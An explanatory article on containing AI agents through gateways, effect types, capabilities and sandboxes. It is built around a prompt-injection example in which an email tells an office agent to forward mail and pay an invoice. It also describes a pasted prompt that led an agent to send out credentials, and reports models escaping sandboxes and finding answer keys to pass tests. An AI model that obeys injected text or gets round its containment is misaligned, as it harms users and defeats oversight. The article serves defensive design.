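# Separating computation from effect: capabilities, sandboxes and mediated tools for software that acts

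## What it means to separate deciding from acting

Most software both works out what to do and does it. A payroll program, for example, calculates a salary and then sends the payment order to the bank. Separating computation from effect means giving these two jobs to different components. One component computes and returns a request. A second component, which the first cannot alter or bypass, carries out the request, narrows it or refuses it. An effect is any change or disclosure outside the program that causes it, such as a written file, a sent message or a payment. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory in the 1970s, for computers shared by many people. The same problem now arises with agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and carry out the actions specified in its output. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to continue the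 text it receives.

For example, a user named Priya might ask an agent that works as her office assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Daniel, a colleague. The agent has four tools, meaning functions it can run: `read_emails`, `send_email`, `fetch_page` for web pages and `pay_invoice`. This task needs only the first two, but Priya also uses the agent for other work. Two of the emails are ordinary. The third comes from a stranger and contains a passage telling the agent to forward the other emails to an outside address, then pay the attached invoice. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) illustrate the risk with an almost identical request in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

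### The agent loop

The assistant handles Priya's request in a cycle.

1. The surrounding program assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, Priya's request and a description of the four tools, and passes it to the model.
2. The model returns more text. This is either a reply for Priya or a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the program run a named function with given arguments, for example `{"tool": "read_emails", "count": 3}`.
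3. The program recognises the format, runs `read_emails` and receives three messages from the mail server.
4. The program appends the messages to the conversation and passes the whole text, now longer, back to the model.
5. The model returns a second tool call. If all goes well, this is `send_email` with Daniel's address and a summary. If the model follows the stranger's passage, it is `send_email` with the outside address, or `pay_invoice`.
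6. The program runs that call, appends the result and continues until the model returns an ordinary reply.

The problem arises at step 4, when the program feeds the conversation to the model as a single string, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which came from a tool. Models are trained to respect these markers and usually do, but nothing guarantees that they will. Prompt injection is text in data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. Attackers can plant it in emails, documents and code repositories, among other places (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

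At step 5, however, nothing has yet happened to Priya's mailbox or her bank account. The model has produced text, and as Costa and colleagues point out, the application is responsible for executing the call or declining to. Their formal description of the loop makes the point exactly. They treat the model and each tool as functions:

- model: (messages, tool descriptions) → tool call or reply
- tool: (datastore, arguments) → (new datastore, result)

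The datastore represents everything the tools can read or change. It is part of the tool's type but not the model's, so querying the model leaves the datastore *d* unchanged, while running a tool replaces it with a new datastore *d′*. Every effect therefore passes through the one line of the program that runs tools, and a check there can cover them all. In the simplest design, which Costa and colleagues call the basic planner, that line runs whatever call the model returns without checking it.

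If a tool runs arbitrary code, a single call can have any number of effects, and checking the call alone reveals little about them. Reading can also have an effect. Calling `fetch_page` with a web address that contains the text of an email sends that text to whoever owns the server.

### Authority, and the component that checks it

The authority of a program is the set of effects it can bring about, directly or through other programs that act for it. Priya's assistant can write to anyone, request any web address and pay any invoice the bank will accept. The bank's software moves the money, but the payment still belongs to the assistant's authority. Much of this authority is ambient: the assistant has it because Priya runs it, and can use it by merely naming a resource. When the assistant opens a file, it supplies a file name, and the operating system checks whether Priya may open that file.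 That check cannot tell a request that serves Priya from one that serves the stranger. (Capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it, are one remedy.)

This arrangement violates the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. Priya's request requires only the privileges to read three messages and send one to Daniel. With only those privileges, the assistant could neither forward the emails to the stranger nor pay the invoice, whatever the model returned. The stranger could still distort the summary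 that Daniel receives, because the job requires the assistant to read the stranger's email and pass on its content.

A developer, though, chooses the tools before Priya has typed anything. Something has to narrow the assistant's authority while it runs, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described what such a component needs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Anderson's panel assumed a hostile user with legitimate access who could write and run programs of his own. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The panel set three requirements:

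- Nobody must be able to tamper with the monitor, since a check that an attacker can rewrite protects nothing.
- The monitor must run on every access. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
- The monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise there is no basis for claiming that it works in all cases.

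The panel checked a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not apply to every access. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

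The same three questions apply to a gateway, the component between an agent and its tools that allows, narrows or refuses each tool call. If another tool lets the agent run commands on a computer that stores the mail password, those commands can reach the mail server without passing through the gateway. If the agent can edit the file that holds the gateway's rules, it can tamper with them. And if the gateway uses a second language model to judge tool calls, nobody can test the gateway's behaviour completely, because it depends on an enormous number of numerical parameters.

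The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means that the guarantee depends on these parts, not that they are reliable. If the guarantee is that the assistant sends mail to nobody but Daniel, the trusted computing base includes the gateway and its rules, the code of `send_email`, the store that holds the mail password and the operating system beneath them. The model and the emails are outside it. The main benefit of separating deciding from acting is that it removes the model from the trusted computing base, but what remains can still fail. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that well-tested isolation software held up across the company's products, while flaws appeared in components the company had built itself.

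### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by their source. A user may direct the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness. The model may do harm that nobody asked for. Or an outsider may attack through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses, as in prompt injection.

Harm that starts with the model doesn't always come from a mistake. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach) to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

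A gateway that permits mail only to Daniel blocks the message to the outside address whether the model misread the request, took a shortcut or obeyed the stranger, because the gateway only checks the call against a rule. Separating deciding from acting therefore handles program errors and outside attacks in the same way, without judging intent, provided the rules do not permit the harmful effect.

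Whether the rules constrain a user depends on who sets them. Priya's employer can cap the payments she makes through the assistant, and the cap holds even if she is careless or dishonest. If Priya writes the rules herself, she can also relax them. Anderson's panel had already required systems to limit each program to what an external authority had approved for its user.

### Why training and classifiers do not replace it

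Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injected instructions, and they can add classifiers, which are models that scan incoming text or proposed actions for signs of an attack. This has worked better than many people expected. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure. For the earlier Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on a Gray Swan test of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

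A small success rate matters because a stranger who can email Priya once can email her a hundred times. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 9.5% for *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 100. The measured figure is lower, presumably because nearly every attempt fails in some scenarios while an early attempt succeeds in others, but it is still about fifty times the single-attempt rate.

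According to TechFeed, Anthropic dropped the older benchmark because its models had nearly saturated it, and replaced it with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. Attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The change from May to July does not show a trend, because the attacks changed. OpenAI's own tests show that direct attacks, typed into the chat, are much easier to resist than indirect attacks, which are hidden in content, as in Priya's case. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed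 against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. In October 2026 OpenAI put the robustness of GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

These rates depend heavily on the attacker and the setting. In the new benchmark, 0.5% of single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. The rate was 7.03% when an adaptive attack tool targeted it in a coding environment, and safeguards outside the model reduced that to 2.09%, as VentureBeat reports. The Decoder reports a success rate of zero for attacks on Opus 5 in the browser, but only with a product feature switched on that scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions before they run, so even the best of these results relies partly on a check at the tool call.

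Unknown attacks are a further problem. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-Red earns a reward for each failure it provokes, and the defending models earn rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that an early version found a technique that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Training has since cut that rate to below a tenth, but GPT-5.1 had the weakness before anyone measured it. More attack data does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many repeats of the same attack. Anderson concluded in 1972 that teams who test a system by attacking it can reveal flaws, but that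 the system's security remains unknown when they find none.

Some attacks show no detectable signs. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of login credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences depend on what the user wants, so they did not flag instructions that came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the file out of the agent's reach would have prevented the theft every time.

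Training is still useful. A rule about recipients would not stop the stranger's text from distorting the summary, because Daniel would receive the summary through a permitted call. A model trained to ignore that text would help. Anthropic advises containing the agent's environment first and then steering the model. The mechanisms below all contain the agent, at different points between the model's output and the effect.

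| Mechanism | What it constrains | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that return descriptions of actions | What the program can do itself: compute a value and nothing more | The interpreter that carries out the descriptions, and the language that rules out other effects |
| Capabilities | Which resources a program can use at all | The runtime or operating system that makes references unforgeable, and the code that hands them out |
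| Sandboxes | Which files, network destinations and system services code can reach | The operating system kernel or virtual-machine software, and the configuration |
| Network proxies and credential stores | Where data can leave, and under whose account | The proxy, and the store that keeps the credentials outside the sandbox |
| Checks on tool calls | The function and arguments of each call | The gateway and its rules |
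| Fixed plans | The order and choice of calls after the agent reads untrusted data | The planner, which sees only the user's request, and the program that executes the plan |
| Labels on data | Which data can influence or enter which call | The labels on each source, the code that carries them along, and the rules |
| Held or reversible effects | When an effect becomes final | The component that holds or restores, and whoever approves the release |

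## Programs that describe actions instead of performing them

A program can separate deciding on an action from performing it by returning a description of the action as an ordinary value, such as a record with the fields `to` and `body` for a message. The message is sent only when separate code, called the interpreter, reads the record and performs the action. The technique comes from functional programming, where a function is called pure if it computes a result from its arguments and has no effects.

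### One program, three interpreters

In pseudocode, Priya's assistant might look like this:

```
def assistant(results):                 # pure: returns a description
    if len(results) == 0: return ReadEmails(3)
    if len(results) == 1: return SendEmail("Daniel", summarise(results[0]))
    if len(results) == 2 and has_invoice(results[0]):
        return PayInvoice(invoice_in(results[0]))
    return Done()

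def run(program, perform):
    results = []
    action = program(results)
    while action != Done():
        results.append(perform(action))
        action = program(results)
    return results
```

The function `assistant` takes the results of all earlier actions and returns the next request. It stands in for the model in the agent loop and shares its weakness, because it asks to pay any invoice it finds in the mail, including the stranger's. The function `run` is the surrounding program. It hands each request to `perform` and feeds the result back. Three versions of `perform` give three interpreters:

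```
def execute(action):     return call_tool(action)
def log_only(action):    write_log(action); return sample_result(action)
def no_payments(action):
    return "refused" if is_payment(action) else call_tool(action)
```

Without any change to `assistant`, the same three requests now have different consequences:

| Request | `execute` | `log_only` | `no_payments` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ReadEmails(3)` | The mail server returns three emails | The log gains a line, and the program gets sample emails | The mail server returns three emails |
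| `SendEmail("Daniel", …)` | Daniel receives the summary | The log gains a line | Daniel receives the summary |
| `PayInvoice(…)` | The bank pays the stranger | The log gains a line | The program gets the answer "refused" |

The logging interpreter has to return sample emails, because the later requests depend on them. The table is based on copies of Priya's three emails. A dry run shows only the requests that its sample data triggers, so if these emails contained no invoice, the log would show no payment, and Priya would learn nothing about the request that matters most.

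This works only if `assistant` has no other way to act. In Python or JavaScript, it could load a networking library and contact the bank directly, and a caller could not tell from its name and arguments. In those languages, returning descriptions is a convention that careless or hostile code can break.

### Effects in the type

Haskell, a purely functional language, enforces the convention through types. A type describes what kind of value an expression produces, and the compiler checks all types before the program runs. An expression of type `String` produces text. An expression of type `IO String` produces a description of an action that may have effects and then delivers text. Two of the assistant's functions would have these types:

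```
summarise :: [Email] -> String
sendEmail :: Address -> String -> IO ()
```

The first takes a list of emails and returns text. The second takes an address and a text and returns an action. The empty brackets mean the action delivers no useful result. A reader can tell from the first line alone that `summarise` sends nothing.

Peyton Jones and Wadler (1993), in *Imperative functional programming*, proposed this model at a time when input and output were an awkward part of purely functional languages. It is based on monads. For this purpose, a monad is a type of descriptions with one operation that wraps a plain value as an action and another that chains actions together:

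```
(>>=) :: IO a -> (a -> IO b) -> IO b
```

The chaining operation takes an action and a function that chooses the next action from the first one's result, much as `run` passes results back to `assistant`. It returns a larger description without performing anything. The Haskell runtime performs a single action, called `main`, and every other action runs only as part of it. Ordinary Haskell has no function that turns an `IO String` into a `String`, so any code that uses an action's result must have an `IO` type. The type of every function that leads to an effect, directly or through other functions, therefore includes `IO`.

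*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a calculator in which a language model writes a Haskell program for each question. The program must have type `Int`, meaning that it produces a whole number. If a user asks the calculator to delete all files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, the model might write code that does both. The delete command has an `IO` type, so the compiler rejects the program and nothing runs.

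`IO` is a coarse type because it covers both reading the clock and paying an invoice. A library author can define a narrower type, say `Office`, that wraps `IO` and exports only `readEmails` and `sendEmail`. The author keeps private the function that turns any `IO` action into an `Office` action. A program of type `Office ()` can combine the two exported operations with any pure code, but it cannot pay an invoice. A program that tries to do so fails the type check and never starts, whereas the `no_payments` interpreter blocks a payment when the running program requests it.

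Types and run-time checks also work together. The *Safe Haskell* chapter of the manual for the Haskell compiler GHC describes an untrusted module that uses a type called `RIO`, whose write operation first checks whether the program may write to the file.

### Effect handlers

With `IO`, the runtime interprets every action. Effect handlers let a programmer choose a different interpreter for one part of a program. They grew out of exception handlers, which catch an error raised inside a block of code and run other code in response. In 2009, according to *Fibred Computational Effects* (2017), Plotkin and Pretnar generalised exception handlers to all algebraic effects. An effect is algebraic if equations describe how its operations behave. For a memory cell, one such equation is that reading just after writing 5 gives 5.

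A handler works in three steps:

1. The program reaches an operation such as `perform PayInvoice(x)` and pauses.
2. The nearest enclosing handler for `PayInvoice` receives the invoice and a resumption, which is a function that represents the rest of the paused computation.
3. The handler calls the resumption with a real or invented result, or discards it and so ends the block early, as an exception would.

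If the nearest handler does not cover an operation, it passes outwards to the next handler and finally to the host system. Each version of `perform` above could be such a handler. In languages with effect types, a function's type lists the operations that it may leave to its callers. For example, if a function contains a block that can send mail and pay invoices, and a handler inside the function refuses all payments, the function's type lists only sending mail.

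*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for agents, dropping handled operations from the type can hide too much. Suppose an agent that reviews code may read a repository but must never request a write. If someone adds a write to its program and wraps it in a dry-run handler, the type stays the same and the compiler accepts the change. ETAS, an experimental language for agents, therefore also records every request in order, whether or not a handler intercepts it. A rule can forbid a request or require an approval request before it. The compiler proves the rule where it can and otherwise leaves a run-time check.

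Such a rule covers only the order of requests. Checking whether the human answered yes is left to an ordinary `if` statement in the program and to the host's own permission check. The safety tests were small and involved no attacker. The compiler accepted two valid programs and rejected four with planted faults, and a coding agent behaved as expected in ten scripted scenarios.

### Where the type check stops

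Effect types are meant to guarantee that code cannot perform an effect missing from its type. The guarantee fails if the language has a way around its types, and Haskell has several. The best known is `unsafePerformIO`, which performs an action and presents the result as a plain value. *Safe Haskell*, a 2011 conference talk by Terei, Mazières and colleagues, describes a website that runs plugins uploaded by strangers. One plugin has the type `a -> a`, so it accepts a value of any type and returns one of the same type. A pure function with that type can do little except return its argument, but `unsafePerformIO` lets the plugin hide arbitrary actions. Template Haskell, which generates code during compilation, also gets around the types because it can reach the private parts of a module, including the function that would turn any `IO` action into an `Office` action.

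*Safe Haskell*, the 2012 paper by Terei, Mazières and colleagues that followed the talk, presents a language extension that closes these loopholes. Untrusted modules compile in a restricted language without the unsafe features. Some useful libraries need those features internally, so their authors can mark them as trustworthy, and the user decides which of them to trust. The libraries the user trusts become part of the trusted computing base, along with the compiler, the runtime and the module that defines `Office`.

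Foreign code needs similar trust. Haskell programs can call C functions, but the compiler cannot check whether a C function matches the type the programmer declared for it. Safe Haskell therefore requires an `IO` type for every C function that an untrusted module imports. The type system does not apply at all to a separate program that the Haskell program starts.

These types also do not limit time or memory. A function of type `Int` may run forever or fill the computer's memory without returning a number. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a model writes parts of a running program, leaves these problems to run-time budgets. It also offers a cap on how deeply model calls can nest, which the types do not limit either.

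Even where the claim holds, it concerns only kinds of action. An email to Daniel and an email to the stranger's outside address have the same type, and so do a correct summary and a distorted one. A programmer can make types more specific by including conditions on the data. Zhou and colleagues did this for an agent that compiles bibliographies. The function that writes to the bibliography file accepts only records of type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent can get only by fetching them from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. In 100 tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 for an ordinary agent with web search. But the agent could still cite a genuine paper unrelated to the topic.

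### Language models that write typed code

Most agents request one tool call at a time. A model can instead write a short program that calls several tools and processes their results. A compiler can then check the program before any effect occurs.

Zhou and colleagues built such a system, ELBA, in Haskell. The developer's program calls the function `agent` with a prompt, a list of permitted functions and a required type, such as `Office ()`. The model writes a program, and ELBA runs it if it has that type. If it doesn't, ELBA sends the compiler's error message back to the model, which tries again. The generated program may itself call `agent`, for example to decide what to do after reading an email. The inner call is subject to the same type or a stricter one, so it cannot gain an effect that the outer program lacks.

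The team proved that any property Haskell guarantees for all well-typed programs still holds when `agent` is added. The proof replaces each call to `agent` with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer and runs it. The result is an ordinary Haskell program, so the original guarantee applies. The proof doesn't depend on the model's honesty or skill, but it adds no protection beyond what the types already provide.

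In Scala 3, a mainstream language, any function may normally have effects. The language's experimental capture checking feature adds to each type the set of capabilities, such as file handles, that a value can use. A function that takes text and writes it to the file `f` has type `String ->{f} Unit`, while `String -> Unit` means that the function uses no capability. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built a tool server called TACIT on this feature. It compiles each piece of code that an agent submits and runs the code only if it compiles successfully.

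TACIT's main use of pure functions is to protect confidential data. Reading a protected file gives a value of type `Classified[String]`, and the agent can work on its contents only through the method `map`, which accepts only pure functions:

```
secret.map(text => text.length)         // accepted
secret.map(text => file.write(text))    // rejected: uses file
```

The result of `map` is also classified. If the agent prints it, the user's terminal shows the real value, but the agent receives only a row of asterisks. The value is hidden from the agent because the agent's own model usually runs on another company's servers, so showing it a document discloses the contents to that company. To summarise a confidential report, for example, the agent's code can pass the classified text to a separate, trusted model, whose answer is also classified.

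As with Haskell, the guarantee depends on closing loopholes. TACIT compiles agent code in Scala's safe mode, which bans features such as unchecked type conversions and reflection (looking up parts of a program by name while it runs). If the agent may run external commands, their safety depends on which ones are permitted.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of secret keys and documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, then added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. When the secrets were classified, none appeared in the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. When they were plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked some in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

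They also ran AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in the data agents read. One of 1,926 attacks counted as a success. In that attack, the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in a hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and no rule forbade passing on public reviews.

Zhou and colleagues found that AgentDojo's attacks were no longer a useful test, since current models resisted all of them even without ELBA's policies. They therefore simulated the worst case by replacing an inner agent's instructions with the attacker's text. The four models resisted between 425 and 621 of 735 attacks without the policies, and every attack failed when the policies were in place. The policies in this test relied on run-time labels that follow the data, as well as on types. They also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number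 of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351.

It is less clear whether writing typed code hurts an agent's performance. Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote Scala with agents that made ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations, the Scala agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with all three models. On a set of real programming problems, the one model they tested dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

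LACUNA, which also uses Scala, fared worse. With the stronger of two models, it solved 76.0% of tasks on τ²-bench, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calling. With the weaker model, it solved 29.1%, compared with 33.2%. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe LACUNA's result as on par with ordinary tool calling. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the stronger model's programs in the retail tasks and 89% of the weaker model's programs in one set of telecom tasks. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the difference between their results may have little to do with typed code itself.

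A rejected program at least does no damage. In one of LACUNA's examples, the model writes a program that subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and then returns text where the caller expects a number. In a language that checks types only while the program runs, the subtraction would take effect before the error appeared. LACUNA rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100 and the model can safely try again.

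Capture checking is still developing. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that it takes less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library, so speed is not a serious obstacle. Expressiveness has been harder to achieve. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) note in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* that the checker could not distinguish between kinds of capability. For example, it could not express that a background task may use some capabilities but none tied to the thread that started it. This kept parts of the standard library outside the checked language. The team has since added categories of capability that a type can include or exclude.

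## Capabilities as references that carry the right to act

An effect type can show that a program sends mail, but usually not to whom. A capability is more specific because it is an unforgeable reference to one resource, such as a file or an outgoing mailbox for Daniel. According to *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004), Dennis and Van Horn coined the term in 1966 for an object's name paired with a set of access rights. The best-known argument for combining the two comes from an accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

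### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells the story with some details changed. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also made the compiler record which language features people used, and it kept these records in a SYSX file called STAT. So that the compiler could write to STAT, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

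1. A customer runs the compiler and gives `(SYSX)BILL` as the name of the debugging file.
2. The compiler passes this name to the operating system and asks to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checks the request. The customer has no right to write to BILL, but the compiler has one through its licence, so the file opens.
4. The compiler writes its debugging output over the billing records.

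The compiler is a confused deputy, a program that inadvertently uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence, and nobody could have noticed without examining every place where the compiler writes a file.

Having the compiler check file names doesn't help much. Customers have good reasons to send output to other directories, and some may be entitled to write in SYSX. Banning the name BILL would protect only one file, and someone would have to extend the ban for each new sensitive file.

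Access control lists, which record who may use each resource, do not solve the problem either. Suppose Tymshare replaces the licence with a list for each file, so that the compiler may write to STAT but not to BILL. The attack on BILL now fails at step 3. But the customer can name STAT instead, and the compiler will overwrite the statistics, because it needs the right to write there. The list does not record whether a particular request serves Tymshare or the customer.

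Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities it was using. This would have prevented the accident, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the company also had to control access to things other than files. The rule for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the same job runs differently:

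1. When Tymshare installs the compiler, it gives it a capability to write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX.
2. The customer's command program looks up the debugging file among the customer's own capabilities and passes the matching one to the compiler.
3. The compiler writes debugging output through the customer's capability and statistics through its own.

A customer who asks for BILL or STAT gets no further than step 2. The customer has no capability for either file to pass on, so the compiler never receives the request. The customer can still type either name, but a name is only text and conveys no right. This version fails safely because whoever chooses the file must also supply the right to write to it.

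Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and FreeBSD, supports both styles. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two commands that each copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

`cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. When `cat` runs with redirected input and output, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` needs no other access to the file system, but Unix still gives it the user's full authority.

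### How references spread

The object-capability model applies this idea to whole programs. A program consists of objects, each of which combines some code with the references it holds. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages along these references. An object A can obtain a reference to an object B in four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** A already holds the reference when the system starts.
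- **Parenthood:** A creates B and receives the only reference to it.
- **Endowment:** The object that creates A gives it a reference to B from among its own.
- **Introduction:** An object that holds references to both A and B sends A a message containing the reference to B.

Miller and Shapiro summarize how authority spreads as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Authority can spread along existing references, but not between groups of objects that have no reference between them.

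Suppose Priya's office software consists of four objects. Assistant runs the agent loop, Summariser shortens texts, Outbox sends text to Daniel, and Payments instructs the bank when Priya clicks a button. At the start, the only references are the ones Assistant holds to Summariser and Outbox.

We can find what each object could ever reach by assuming the worst case, in which every object passes on every reference it can. A message may include a reference to its sender so that the receiver can reply. Assistant can therefore give Summariser and Outbox references to itself, and then give each of them a reference to the other.

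| Object | Holds at the start | Can ever reach |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Summariser, Outbox | Summariser, Outbox |
| Summariser | Nothing | Assistant, Outbox |
| Outbox | Nothing | Assistant, Summariser |
| Payments | Nothing | Nothing |

Creating new objects doesn't change this result, because a new object starts only with references its creator already had. An object could connect Assistant to Payments only if it had references to both, and none does. The stranger's email can change the requests the model generates, but it cannot add a reference. Assistant therefore cannot pay the invoice, even though the software contains no rule about invoices.

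Suppose the mail service starts charging a small fee for each message, and the developer gives Outbox a reference to Payments. All four objects are now connected, so in the worst case each can reach all the others. What actually happens depends on Outbox's code. If Outbox pays only the fixed fee and never passes the reference on, Assistant still cannot send Payments a message, but every email Assistant sends now causes a payment.

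Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A permission lets a program act directly on a resource. A program's authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, a program that isn't permitted to read a password file can still learn its contents if a program that is permitted sends it copies.

The distinction determines how a developer can analyse a system. A developer can use a map of references to find an upper limit on authority without reading the code, which is useful when the code may be hostile. The limit is often too loose, as with Outbox. To get a tighter limit, the developer has to read Outbox's code and rely on it, which makes Outbox part of the trusted computing base.

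All this assumes that objects have no other way to interact. The assumption fails in C++, where a program can turn any number into a pointer, and in Java, where objects can share global variables. As with Haskell's types, a language has to close these loopholes before its references can serve as capabilities.

### Attenuation and revocation

A capability gives permanent and complete access to whatever it refers to. To give away less, a program creates a new object that stands in front of the original. The following pseudocode creates a restricted mailer and a mailer that its owner can switch off:

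```
def only_to(mailer, recipient):
    def send(body):
        return mailer.send(recipient, body)
    return send

def revocable(target):
    def forward(message):
        if target is None: return "revoked"
        return target(message)
    def revoke():
        nonlocal target
        target = None
    return forward, revoke

to_daniel = only_to(mailer, "Daniel")
temporary, cancel = revocable(to_daniel)
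```

The function `to_daniel` is an example of attenuation, which means passing on a weaker capability than the one held. Its holder can choose the text but not the recipient. Attenuation can also limit a folder to read-only access or a payment function to ten pounds.

Priya's program gives the assistant `temporary` and keeps `cancel`. While the task runs, `temporary` forwards each message to `to_daniel`. When the program calls `cancel`, the forwarding stops. If the assistant has given `temporary` to a helper, the helper loses access too, because it only had the forwarder. Redell described this design in 1974.

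The language must keep the variables `mailer` and `target` private. Ordinary Python does not, since any code that holds `to_daniel` can inspect the function and extract the full mailer. The forwarder also fails if the target exposes a reference to itself. If the mailer's reply contained one, the assistant could keep using the mailer after the cancellation. A more thorough version, called a membrane, wraps every reference that passes through it in another forwarder.

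Forwarders also complicate audits. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised resource. The list would show permissions, so it would leave out a program that reaches the resource through a forwarder. A developer who follows good practice by using forwarders to restrict access therefore makes the list less complete.

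### Three objections

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes three claims that many researchers believed at the time: that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, that they cannot confine a program, and that they cannot be revoked.

The claim that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent comes from a table called the access matrix, which has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access control list stores one column with its resource, while a capability system stores each row with its user or program. Since both record the same table, the two seem equally powerful.

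Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows permissions at a single moment and leaves out how programs name resources and how permissions change. With access lists, a program names a file and the system looks up the right separately. That separation made the Tymshare accident possible. Lists also have to name the users or programs they cover. Programs start and stop constantly, so in practice administrators list user accounts, and every program Priya runs gets the same rights. In a capability system, a program can start a helper with a few of its own references, without an administrator having to edit a list.

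The second objection is that anyone who holds a capability can pass it on, so nothing stops it from spreading. In 1984, Boebert described an attack on a computer with a secret level and a public level, where information may flow from public to secret but not back. A secret program may read public files but not write to them.

1. A public program holds a capability to write to a public file. It stores this capability in the file itself.
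2. The secret program reads the file and obtains the capability.
3. The secret program uses it to copy secrets into the public file.

The attack requires a system that treats capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems distinguish them, with separate rights for reading data and reading capabilities. If the secret program may read data but not capabilities from the public level, step 2 fails.

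A program also needs a reference to another program before it can send anything to that program. KeyKOS, an operating system Hardy worked on, used this to confine untrusted programs. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the method with a customer who wants to enter financial data into a calculator program from a manufacturer she doesn't trust. She takes only the code from the manufacturer, starts it herself and supplies all its initial references, so the calculator has no connection to the manufacturer. This doesn't work for a calculator that the manufacturer runs on its own website, because the customer can't tell what else it is connected to.

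Miller and colleagues concede that nobody can take a capability away from its holder, but a forwarder can make it useless, which serves the same purpose as revocation.

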